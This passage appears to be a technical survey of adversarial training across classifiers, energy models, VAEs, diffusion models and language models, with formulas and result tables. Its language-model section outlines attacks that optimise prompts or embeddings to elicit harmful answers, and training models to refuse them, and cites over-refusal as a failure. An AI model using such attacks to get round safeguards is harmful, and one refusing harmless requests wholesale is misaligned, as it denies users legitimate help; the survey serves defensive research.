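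The energy formulas suggest why. Training an energy-based model lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images to which the model assigns high probability. PGD training is similar because the attack finds images with low E(x*), and the weight update reduces E(x*, y) − E(x*), which partly works to raise E(x*). *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) developed this connection and attributed the natural look of the images to a smooth E(x, y). On a smooth surface, following the gradient for many steps leads to a sensible image instead of getting stuck on small irregularities.

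Researchers usually score such images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of another network's features for generated and real images, with lower scores being better. In Yin's 2022 comparison, images from the ten detectors had an FID of 50.4 and those from the PGD-trained ResNet-50 had 61.8, using the same seven-step attack. This supports the claim that the detectors had learned more about what each class looks like, though their robustness remains uncertain.

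The starting image can matter more than the classifier. Mirza and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images from one highly robust ℓ∞ model, and the FID (lower is better) fell from 357 to 65 when they started from a normal distribution fitted to each class's training images instead of random noise. Much of the quality evidently came from the statistics of the training images, which the classifier then refined.

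Greater robustness also doesn't guarantee better images. With the same sampling method, that model's images had an FID of 97, compared with 72 for a much less robust PGD-trained network. A version trained for ℓ2 robustness did far better, at 31.

### Training the classifier and the energy model together

JEM, the joint energy-based model from the 2019 paper, trains the classifier to model images deliberately. It maximises

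log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is ordinary classification. The second needs sample images from the model, which JEM draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

x ← x − (c²/2) ∇ₓE(x) + c · noise

Like PGD, JEM's sampling procedure takes repeated steps along a gradient with respect to the image, but it adds random noise at every step and has no perturbation budget. JEM took 20 such steps per training iteration and reached 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

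Training with SGLD is unstable, and the resulting classifier is not very robust. Adding PGD helped with both problems. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports that training the classifier on adversarial examples made JEM training more stable. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) reports that replacing PGD with SGLD while training a combined classifier and image discriminator made the model less robust and caused trouble with convergence. SGLD was better than PGD only for improving images after training, probably because its noise lets it explore more possibilities.

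Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, combine the two in a method called EB-JDAT. It models clean images x, attacked images x̃ and labels y together:

log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y|x̃, x) + log p(x̃|x) + log p(x)

The first term is cross-entropy on attacked images, as in PGD training, and the last is JEM's term for modeling clean images. The middle term, which is new, uses a five-step search for a high-energy image within 8/255 of the clean one. The weight update then reduces the energy gap between the two.

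Jiang and colleagues justify this by observing that attacked images have high energy, which seems to contradict Beadini and Masi. But Jiang and colleagues plotted E(x, y), which an attack raises by making the correct label less likely, while Beadini and Masi plotted E(x), which PGD lowers.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Jiang and colleagues, with AutoAttack at its standard settings. JEAT is the joint training method from the 2021 study of generative capability. JEM++ and SADAJEM are faster, more stable versions of JEM that EB-JDAT can build on.

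| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.4 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.2 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
| With the energy term for attacked images | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
| Full EB-JDAT, on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |
| Full EB-JDAT, on SADAJEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.4 |

Joint training greatly improves the generated images. The energy term for attacked images lowers the FID from 173.5 to 42.6, and JEM's model of clean images lowers it by only another three points. The energy terms also made training more stable, whereas training with cross-entropy alone collapsed at epoch 41.

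The robustness results are harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues describe the version trained with cross-entropy alone as standard adversarial training. Yet it scores 62.96%, well above the 50–56% of the nine adversarial training methods in their main comparison, all on the same architecture. Adding the energy terms raises the score by less than two points on JEM++. Most of EB-JDAT's advantage must therefore come from something else in the set-up, such as how it searches for attacked images, or from weaknesses in the test.

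There is some reason to doubt these results, because Jiang and colleagues used no adaptive attack in this comparison, and AutoAttack lowered the JEM++ version's accuracy by only 0.1 points more than PGD-20 did. For eight of the nine other methods, the difference was between two and eight points. The paper's introduction also gives its best accuracy under AutoAttack as 68.76%, but its main comparison lists that figure under PGD-20 and gives 66.12% for AutoAttack. Both figures are below the 74.97% reported by Wu and colleagues, who used a different architecture and far more data.

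Since JEM's sampling adds little to the images in this ablation, replacing it is an obvious next step. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use adversarial training both to make the classifier robust and to train the energy model without SGLD. In a 2026 version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, they report that their model is the first such hybrid to train stably on high-resolution images. They claim that its 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images match those of VAR-d16, which generates images from coarse to fine, and surpass those of the diffusion models ADM-G and LDM-4-G. Both diffusion models date from 2021, so VAR-d16 is the more demanding comparison.

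## What does PGD training do for models that generate images or text?

When PGD training is used on a classifier, the attack increases the model's error in predicting labels. Generators don't predict labels, so researchers have to choose another quantity for the attack to increase, such as the error in a reconstructed image, the error in a denoising step, or the probability of a harmful answer. The benefits also differ, and some of these methods improve the generated images without making the model harder to attack.

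### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a code, which is a normal distribution over hidden variables z. The decoder turns a sample of z back into an image. An attacker changes the image slightly so that its code changes a lot and the decoder produces a different image.

According to *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), an attack on a VAE can succeed if a small change in the image causes a large change in the latent code, or if a small change in the code causes a large change in the reconstruction. PGD training of VAEs has mostly addressed the encoder.

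*Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) traces the encoder's weakness to the usual training objective, the lower bound on the log-likelihood. This objective constrains only the codes of the training images, so the code of a slightly altered digit can end up almost anywhere.

*Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes a remedy that adds altered images to the training. For each image, the program first finds the allowed perturbation that changes the image's code the most. It then updates the model with an objective that also rewards similar codes for the original and the altered image. As in ordinary PGD training, the attack comes just before the weight update.

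*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) writes a similar idea as a single loss:

reconstruction loss + β₁ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + β₂ max_δ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x + δ) )

Here q(z|x) is the code of image x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution. The first two terms are the usual VAE loss with an adjustable weight. The third is the robustness term, and PGD can search for its maximum. This term resembles the second term of TRADES, but uses codes instead of label probabilities.

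Suppose there is one hidden variable, and the attack moves the mean of its distribution from 0.5 to 1.5 without changing the standard deviation σ. The divergence is (1.5 − 0.5)²/(2σ²), which is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 0.5 for σ = 1. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by making its codes less precise, even if the attack moves them just as far. Less precise codes can also produce blurrier reconstructions, so a low penalty does not by itself show that the training has worked.

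Cemgil and colleagues tested the codes in classification and report significantly better accuracy under attack, although the encoder had learned without labels. Robust accuracy applies here because a classifier takes the codes as input. For the reconstructions, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) defines a robustness radius for each image. The VAE counts as robust to any perturbation whose ℓ2 length does not exceed that radius.

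### An encoder for Stable Diffusion

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images and do most of their computation on the compressed versions. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied PGD training to this VAE in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025). They describe their method as the first adversarial training approach designed for VAEs, but Cemgil and colleagues had trained VAEs on adversarial perturbations five years earlier.

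With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, their attack maximises

‖D(E(x + δ)) − x‖₂² + λ · LPIPS( D(E(x + δ)), x )

The first part measures the reconstruction's pixel error. LPIPS compares two images by the features another network extracts, which is closer to how people judge similarity. The attack takes ten steps of size 0.02 within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Training then updates the weights to reduce the same two errors on the attacked image.

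The diffusion model has already learned to read the original codes, so the new encoder must not invent its own. Lee and colleagues therefore freeze the decoder and penalise changes in the codes of clean images:

‖μ(x) − μ₀(x)‖₂² + ‖log σ²(x) − log σ₀²(x)‖₂²

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance from the new encoder, and μ₀ and σ₀² are those from the original. Training is short, with 5,000 updates on batches of 20 images.

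PGD training usually costs a classifier some clean accuracy. Here, most measures of clean reconstruction improved:

| Images | Measure | Original encoder | After PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | PSNR, higher is better | 23.68 | 24.46 |
| COCO | LPIPS, lower is better | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| COCO | FID, lower is better | 8.79 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet | PSNR, higher is better | 23.53 | 24.48 |
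| ImageNet | LPIPS, lower is better | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | FID, lower is better | 3.71 | 3.09 |

PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error. LPIPS became slightly worse, even though the training loss includes it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because the original encoder did not receive the extra training. An encoder trained for 5,000 more updates on clean images would be a better baseline.

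Lee and colleagues also trained a new diffusion model on the codes from each encoder. The FIDs were almost equal, at 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with the new one. Both are poor because training lasted only ten epochs, so the test mainly shows that the new codes remain usable.

PGD training reportedly makes image generators more resistant to two kinds of attack. The first is Nightshade, which poisons training images so that a model learns to generate the wrong thing for a given word. The second is the perturbations that PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze add to pictures to prevent unauthorised editing. In the second case, the "attacker" may be an artist protecting a picture, and a more robust encoder weakens that protection.

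### Why a diffusion model has to react to the perturbation

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from images. For a clean image x and random noise n, the noisy image at time t is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The network sees x_t and predicts n. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

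A denoiser should treat a perturbation δ as extra noise and change its prediction to include it, whereas adversarial training usually aims for the same prediction with and without δ. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, a_t is 0.75 and the noise n is 1. The noisy value is 0.866 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.846. If δ adds 0.1, the network receives 0.946. If it still predicts 1, the recovered pixel is (0.946 − 0.5)/0.866 ≈ 0.52. To recover 0.4, it has to predict 1.2.

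Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, describe this as the difference between invariance and equivariance. An invariant output stays the same when the input changes, whereas an equivariant output changes in a matching way. In a later version, *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026), they tried invariance on CIFAR-10 and got an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for an ordinary diffusion model.

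### Better pictures in fewer steps

*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to solve a mismatch between training and generation that arises without any attacker. The network is trained on correctly made noisy images, but during generation it receives its own earlier output, which contains errors that can build up from step to step. If these inputs stay close to the correct ones, a network that can handle the worst nearby input should also handle them.

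Write n_θ for the network's prediction and ρ for the largest allowed perturbation. The inner problem is

max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ} ‖ n_θ(x_t + δ, t) − n − δ/√(1 − a_t) ‖₂²

The last term is the correction from the one-pixel example, where 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The attack and the weight update use the same loss, as in ordinary PGD training.

The program adds the perturbation δ after adding the noise. Wang and colleagues use a version of FreeAT instead of full PGD. For the same number of weight updates, it was 2.6 times faster than three-step PGD, and the images were about as good or better with all four samplers, the procedures that turn noise into a picture.

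They started from a trained model and compared three ways of continuing its training. One was ordinary training, another added random noise to the input, and the third was adversarial training. These are the FIDs with one of the samplers:

| Images | Generation steps | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.94 | 20.09 | 15.88 |
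| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 5 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 10 | 27.82 | 22.60 | 19.18 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 50 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

The advantage is largest with few steps, which fits the explanation, because each step is then longer and less accurate. With 50 steps, random noise works about as well on this sampler. On another sampler, DDIM, adversarial training still did better at 50 steps, with a CIFAR-10 FID of 3.07 compared with 4.89 for random noise.

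The attack step size needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10 with five steps, a step size of 0.1 gave the FID of 37.15 shown in the table. Halving the step size raised the FID to 51.72, and a step size of 0.5 raised it to 63.73.

Despite the title, these experiments measure sample quality. Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues use a similar loss but do not demonstrate resistance to attacks or tolerance of noisy data.

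### Learning from corrupted pictures

Briglia and colleagues want a model that can learn from bad data. They perturb the noise itself, so the altered input is

x̃_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · (n + δ)

and the prediction should change by exactly δ. The attack maximises

‖ n_θ(x̃_t, t) − n_θ(x_t, t) ‖₂²

and the weight update minimises

‖ n_θ(x_t, t) − n ‖₂² + λ_t ‖ n_θ(x̃_t, t) − n_θ(x_t, t) − δ ‖₂²

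The first part of the update is ordinary diffusion training. The second part, modelled on TRADES, compares two predictions of the same network. The size limit on δ and the weight λ_t both change with t.

In TRADES, the attack maximises the term that the update minimises, but here it maximises a different one. Suppose the prediction should change by δ under each of two perturbations, but it changes by 2δ under the first and not at all under the second. Both predictions are wrong by δ, but the attack selects the first perturbation because it maximises only the size of the change. It therefore tends to miss cases where the prediction changes too little.

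The attack is also a single FGSM step from a random start, so this is not strictly PGD training. Single-step training can make a classifier collapse. It still takes about 2.5 times as long as usual training, and full PGD would take even longer.

In the main experiment, Briglia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images and did not tell the program which ones. They then compared the generated images with clean ones. The table gives the FID after ordinary training, followed by the FID after adversarial training:

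| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 7.2 → 28.68 | 3.49 → 19.83 | 9.90 → 57.13 |
| 90% with noise of 0.1 | 58.05 → 24.70 | 54.90 → 14.54 | 53.81 → 44.07 |
| 90% with noise of 0.2 | 102.68 → 24.81 | 96.03 → 16.53 | 95.85 → 44.27 |

Adversarial training helps a lot on noisy data, where the ordinary model learns to reproduce the noise and the adversarially trained one mostly leaves it out. On clean data, it worsens the FID, making it four to six times as high. Briglia and colleagues call this increase slight and note that the images look smoother, with less clutter in the background. But that clutter is part of the data, so a model that removes it represents clean photographs less accurately.

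The direction of the perturbation also matters here. With random instead of adversarial perturbations, the CIFAR-10 FID was 79.21 at the lower noise level and 68.04 at the higher one. The paper describes the random version as far better than the baseline, but at the lower noise level its FID is worse than the ordinary model's 58.05.

When both models learned from clean CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained one produced fewer near-copies of its training images. Briglia and colleagues interpret this as less memorisation, but smoother images may also explain it, because a model that blurs everything would produce fewer close matches. Comparing the two models at similar image quality would help distinguish these explanations.

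Adding the adversarial loss only at the end of training takes less computation. On faces with noise of 0.1, using it for only the last 100 epochs gave a worse FID (23.3) than using it from the start (14.54).

### Attacking the denoising path

Briglia and colleagues also tested their model against an attacker who interferes with generation. At chosen steps, the attack alters the half-finished image so that the model's estimate of the next one moves as far as possible. The size limit at each step is the standard deviation of the noise that the process itself uses there. This table gives the FIDs when the attack covers part or all of the 1,000 steps:

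| Attack | Model | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 49.8 | 131.7 | 243.4 |
| FGSM | Adversarially trained | 19.29 | 52.0 | 127.7 |
| PGD-20 | Ordinary | 55.7 | 134.5 | 248.1 |
| PGD-20 | Adversarially trained | 22.7 | 55.8 | 128.6 |
| PGD-20 with averaged gradients | Ordinary | 57.6 | 132.7 | 248.6 |
| PGD-20 with averaged gradients | Adversarially trained | 25.9 | 61.2 | 132.6 |

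The adversarially trained model does much better in every test, though both models fail when the attack covers all the steps. Averaging the gradient over five noise samples, a form of EOT, makes little difference.

PGD-20 is barely stronger than FGSM, which may be partly due to its settings. Each of its 20 steps is one-twentieth of the size limit, so together they cover only half the width of the allowed region. The attack is also computed from only the next denoising step. Following the gradient through all the remaining steps to the finished image could do more damage, but it would take a lot of computation.

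An attacker who can alter every half-finished image already controls the generator and could simply replace its output. Briglia and colleagues therefore present the attack as a tool for analysis rather than a practical threat.

### Attacks through the prompt

Most people who misuse a generator can change only the prompt. Text-to-image models turn the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its words, and gradient steps can change these as easily as pixels. *Finding DoRI* (2025) searches for embeddings that make a diffusion model reproduce pictures it has memorised from its training data, then fine-tunes the model against them.

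The researchers also attacked the fine-tuned model with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for actual prompts, and the prompts it found did not bring back the memorised pictures. This is better evidence that the model resists other attacks than the paper's argument that its own attack is the strongest available, so a model that resists it must also resist the others. A weaker attack can succeed where a generally stronger one fails, as AutoAttack's results on classifiers showed.

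### Language models

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD can't move a token by a small amount, because the list has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". If the list has 32,000 tokens, a 20-token addition to a prompt has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms. Attacks on the text itself can use gradients to pick promising replacements, but they then have to test many of them. For example, testing 500 candidates at each of 100 steps takes 50,000 forward passes for one prompt.

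Training on such attacks is therefore very slow. A cheaper way is to perturb the embeddings. Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request and h a harmful answer to it. The inner problem is

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} log p_θ( h | e + δ )

so the attack looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. The weight update then makes a refusal r more likely under the same perturbation. A simple version of the full loss is

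−log p_θ( r | e + δ ) + λ · (ordinary loss on harmless requests)

The second part is essential. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing every request.

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network, adding δ to the activations of a chosen layer before the remaining layers run. Changes at this depth can represent a shift in meaning that no small change to the embeddings would produce. But they may also create internal states that no real prompt can cause, in which case some of the training is wasted on a threat that doesn't exist.

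A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any token, and an attacker who rewrites the prompt changes the embeddings much more than a small perturbation δ does. A model that resists small continuous changes may therefore still fail on real adversarial prompts, so researchers have to test it on them.

Early tests were encouraging, though all the models were small by current standards. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained five models of two to seven billion parameters on embedding attacks. The models became substantially more resistant to text attacks, which were not used in training, and stayed useful for ordinary tasks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used latent perturbations. Their method did better than an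 earlier one that trained on optimised text attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation.

Tests of such models need at least two figures, the share of harmful requests the model answers under attack and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Suppose model A answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, while model B answers no harmful requests but refuses 40% of harmless ones. B looks safer on the first figure alone, but few people would want to use it.

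### Four meanings of "robust"

| Model | What the attack increases | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Loss on the correct label | Share of images still labelled correctly |
| VAE | Change in the code, or reconstruction error | Similarity between images, or accuracy of a classifier that reads the codes |
| Diffusion model | Error or change in the predicted noise | FID of a large set of generated images |
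| Language model | Probability of a harmful answer | Harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused |

FID doesn't count individual failures as robust accuracy does, so an FID of 22.7 under attack doesn't show how many images the attack spoiled. FID can even improve when generation is disturbed. Halving the number of generation steps lowered the FID of Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 28.68 to 24.34, where lower is better.

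For language models, each answer can count as harmful or harmless, so the figures look more like robust accuracy, but they can change with who or what judges the answers. Attacks on these models also have no common perturbation budget, because a limit of 8/255 per pixel has no equivalent for a rewritten prompt, which may share no words with the original.

Some papers that use diffusion models report a robust accuracy, but it is the accuracy of another model. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to make extra training images for a classifier. They reported that the classifier's accuracy under attack was 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

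## Can generative and causal classifiers be robust without adversarial training?

PGD training prepares a classifier for one kind of attack, and much of the classifier's robustness can disappear when the attacker switches to another norm or moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by modelling how images are produced. For example, a classifier that models how a 7 is written and how it is then shifted to the left might recognise the shifted digit even if its training data contained no shifts and no attacks.

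Generative and causal classifiers have resisted some attacks on small greyscale digits without adversarial training. Stronger attacks broke several early classifiers of colour photographs, and the high robustness scores of more recent ones depend heavily on how researchers attacked them.

### How deep CAMA models a manipulation

Zhang and colleagues built this argument into deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model), which they introduced in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its causal graph gives an image x three causes: the label y, fixed causes z such as handwriting style, and a manipulation m such as a shift or rotation. None of the three affects the others, so the joint probability factorises as

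p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p_θ(x|y, z, m)

They define a valid attack as an intervention on the manipulation variable m. Such an attack doesn't change the label, the style, or how the two produce the image. A classifier that has learned this process therefore only has to infer which manipulation fits the image.

If all the training images are clean, the program sets m to zero, written do(m = 0). No arrow in the graph leads into m, so this intervention is the same as ordinary conditioning on m = 0. Training raises the lower bound

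log p(x, y|do(m = 0)) ≥ E_q₁[ log ( p_θ(x|y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q₁(z|x, y, m = 0) ) ]

where the network q₁ proposes styles for a given image, label and manipulation. Another network, q₂(m|x), proposes the manipulation from the image alone. It doesn't appear in this bound, so clean images don't train it. If manipulated images are available, the program can add them to the training, and q₂ then learns from them too. Nobody has to label the manipulations.

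To classify an image, the program draws one m from q₂ and K styles z₁, …, z_K for each class c, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y_c|x) ≈ softmax over c of log Σ_k [ p_θ(x|y_c, z_k, m) p(y_c) p(z_k) / q₁(z_k|x, y_c, m) ]

Suppose the picture is a shifted 7. With m = 0, the log-likelihood might be −900 for "7" and −880 for "1", because a centred 1 overlaps the strokes better, so the classifier picks "1". If m represents the shift, the values might be −620 for "7" and −655 for "1", and the classifier picks "7".

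The method depends on finding a suitable m, which is the purpose of test-time fine-tuning. The program takes manipulated test images without their labels and updates only the parts of the model that handle m. The parts for label and style stay fixed, because by assumption the manipulation did not affect them. Since the labels are missing, the objective adds up the possibilities:

log Σ_c exp( lower bound for x and y_c )

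The program combines this with the usual objective on clean, labelled images so that the model doesn't lose what it has learned.

### What the tests of deep CAMA measured

Training an ordinary network on MNIST digits shifted in one direction could make it worse at recognising digits shifted in the other, but deep CAMA did not have this problem. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network. Fine-tuning it on 1% of the shifted test images was enough for it to learn a vertical shift.

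Zhang and colleagues also attacked the MNIST models with FGSM and PGD. Deep CAMA, trained only on clean digits, was much more robust than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy by another 20 to 40 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy.

This gain is hard to interpret as robustness, because the fine-tuning used all of the attacked test images. In the corresponding test on photographs, Zhang and colleagues computed the adversarial examples against the old model, then measured accuracy on them before and after fine-tuning. A white-box attacker who knew about the fine-tuning could attack the adapted model as well. The gain measures recovery from an earlier attack, which is useful but much easier than resisting a new one.

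The photographs came from a two-class CIFAR-10 task, aeroplanes against frogs. Deep CAMA reached 88.85% clean accuracy, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. It was again more robust than the ordinary network before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning usually added another five to eight points. Fine-tuning did not protect it against PGD with a budget of 0.2 either.

The ordinary networks in these comparisons had no adversarial training, so the tests don't show how deep CAMA compares with PGD training. Zhang and colleagues chose the two-class task because classifiers of this type had less than 50% clean accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later tested deep CAMA on all ten classes in *CausalDiff* and measured 32.19% accuracy on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

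The causal graph also doesn't fit white-box attacks. It assumes that m is independent of the label, but PGD chooses each change using the correct label and the model's own gradient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design "excludes gradient-based adversarial attacks" and leave these to future work, so their theory doesn't cover the attacks behind their PGD results.

The theory is more convincing for tables of measurements. Let x be effects of the label, c other causes of those effects, and a the causes of the label. Bayes' rule then gives

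p(y|a, x, c) = p(y|a) p(x|y, c) / Σ_y′ p(y′|a) p(x|y′, c)

The probability of c has cancelled out, so if a model has learned p(x|y, c) correctly, an attacker gains nothing by changing c, and thereby x. In tests on synthetic data, deep CAMA resisted such changes much better than an ordinary network. Its robustness declined when Zhang and colleagues deliberately assigned several variables the wrong causal role.

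### Deep Bayes under stronger attacks

Before deep CAMA, Li and colleagues tested whether generative classifiers that don't model manipulations are robust. Their deep Bayes classifiers use hidden variables z and differ in which variables depend on which. For example, the image may depend on both z and the label, or only on z. Each version classified more than 98% of clean MNIST images correctly.

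Li and colleagues attacked four versions with budgets of up to 0.3. The momentum attack is similar to PGD but averages the gradient over successive steps. The last column gives accuracy under a transfer attack, which used the same method on a substitute network.

| Model of image x, label y and hidden variables z | PGD | Momentum attack | Transferred momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | 7.7% | 9.0% | 43.0% |
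| p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | 30.8% | 5.0% | 40.9% |
| p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | 5.5% | 6.7% | 46.6% |
| p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.1% |

Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness, because attacks using the true gradient did more damage than transferred attacks. But this shows only that the gradients were somewhat useful. The second model looks by far the most robust under PGD, yet the momentum attack removes nearly all of that lead, so PGD evidently missed most of the adversarial examples. On the two-class CIFAR task, the momentum attack lowered the same model's accuracy from 65.6% to 37.6%.

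The generative classifiers were more robust than discriminative classifiers with hidden variables, which a single FGSM step could fool at a budget of 0.2. However, the generative classifiers were much less robust than a PGD-trained network. At a budget of 0.3, PGD reduced the four generative models' accuracy to between 2.3% and 29.7% in a separate comparison, while the PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% under their strongest attack. Li and colleagues caution that their models may not resist all attacks.

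Rejecting images with low likelihood detected attacks on MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and above, where the changes to the image are already easy to see. On images of aeroplanes and frogs, it missed attacks with a budget of 0.1, even though people could see those changes too. Li and colleagues suspect that comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to model photographs.

### Analysis by synthesis and the change of norm

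Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate VAE for each digit. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), looks for the best picture of the input that each VAE can draw. It doesn't use the encoder for this, because an attacker could fool it. Instead, it tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score for class c is, up to a constant,

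−(1/2σ²) ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² − (penalty for an unusual code z)

where G_c(z) is the picture that the decoder for class c draws from z.

This score allows a geometric argument for robustness. Suppose a picture of a 7 is 3 units from the nearest 7 that the model can generate and 7 units from the nearest 1, measured in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of length ε can raise the first distance to at most 3 + ε and lower the second to at least 7 − ε. If the penalties are equal, the classifier can't choose "1" until ε reaches 2. Schott and colleagues derive such a bound for each image. The bound assumes that the search has found the nearest images the model can generate, but they consider this realistic because each code has few dimensions.

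A guarantee in ℓ2 implies little about robustness in ℓ∞. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √784 × 0.3 = 8.4, far beyond the 2 units in the example. PGD training against ℓ∞ perturbations has the opposite weakness. Schott and colleagues found that the network from Mądry and colleagues could be fooled by perturbations as small as those that fool undefended networks, measured in ℓ2 or in ℓ0, the number of changed pixels.

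Schott and colleagues report that ABS was more robust than the PGD-trained network in ℓ2 and ℓ0, but less robust in ℓ∞ at 0.3, the budget used to train the network. The ℓ∞ ranking depends on the threshold, since a binary version of ABS would have been more robust than the network at 0.35.

The binary version sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white before classifying the image. A fully black pixel must then change by 0.5 to have any effect, so much of this version's ℓ∞ robustness may come from the thresholding. Schott and colleagues make the same point about PGD training, which they found was not much better in ℓ∞ than simple thresholding.

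They tested ABS more thoroughly than was usual at the time, using gradient attacks, transfer attacks, the Boundary Attack and an attack designed for the model. This last attack finds the wrong digit whose drawing best fits the image, then blends 1% of that drawing into the image at each step until the label changes. Many of the resulting images also looked ambiguous to people, as one would hope from a model that has learned what digits look like.

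### Why a good model of images can still be fooled

The success on MNIST did not carry over to photographs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proved that a nearly perfect generative classifier can still have adversarial examples that no likelihood threshold detects.

Their counterexample uses two classes of points in d-dimensional space. Most points of class 0 lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, and a small share λ₁ lies inside the ball of radius 1. Most points of class 1 lie much further out, and an even smaller share λ₂ lies inside the ball. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. Its only error is to spread class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

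In many dimensions, this error is tiny because almost all the volume is in the shell. With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the ball contains 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00007 of the total volume. Let λ₁ be 0.01 and λ₂ be 0.001. Inside the ball, class 0 is ten times as likely as class 1 under the true distribution, but class 1 is about 14 times as likely as class 0 under the model. An attacker can therefore move a class 0 point from the shell inwards by at most 0.1 and get the wrong label. This works for 99% of class 0, or almost half of all points. The model also assigns the moved point a higher likelihood than the original, so a detector that rejects points with low likelihood would not reject it if it accepted the original. Yet the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is only about 0.02.

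The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that photographs have this geometry. To investigate that, Fetaya and colleagues trained flow models, which are generative models that compute the likelihood exactly. On CIFAR-10, plain likelihood training gave only 56.8% clean accuracy, and an improved design reached 84.0%.

Accuracy is low because likelihood training barely rewards a model for getting the label right. A model's negative log-likelihood, in bits, is the length of the shortest code in which it could store the image. The CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per value, or roughly 10,800 bits per image, and knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 of those bits. For the same reason, an image paired with a wrong label rarely looks like an outlier. A log-likelihood lead of about 14 nats is enough for 99.999% confidence in one class,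 but likelihoods vary far more than that from image to image.

Fetaya and colleagues then added a detector that rejects images with low likelihood. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled their more accurate model and also escaped the detector, within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10:

| Images | C&W attack, adapted to the detector | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack, adapted to the detector |
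|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14% | 36% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 72% | 100% |

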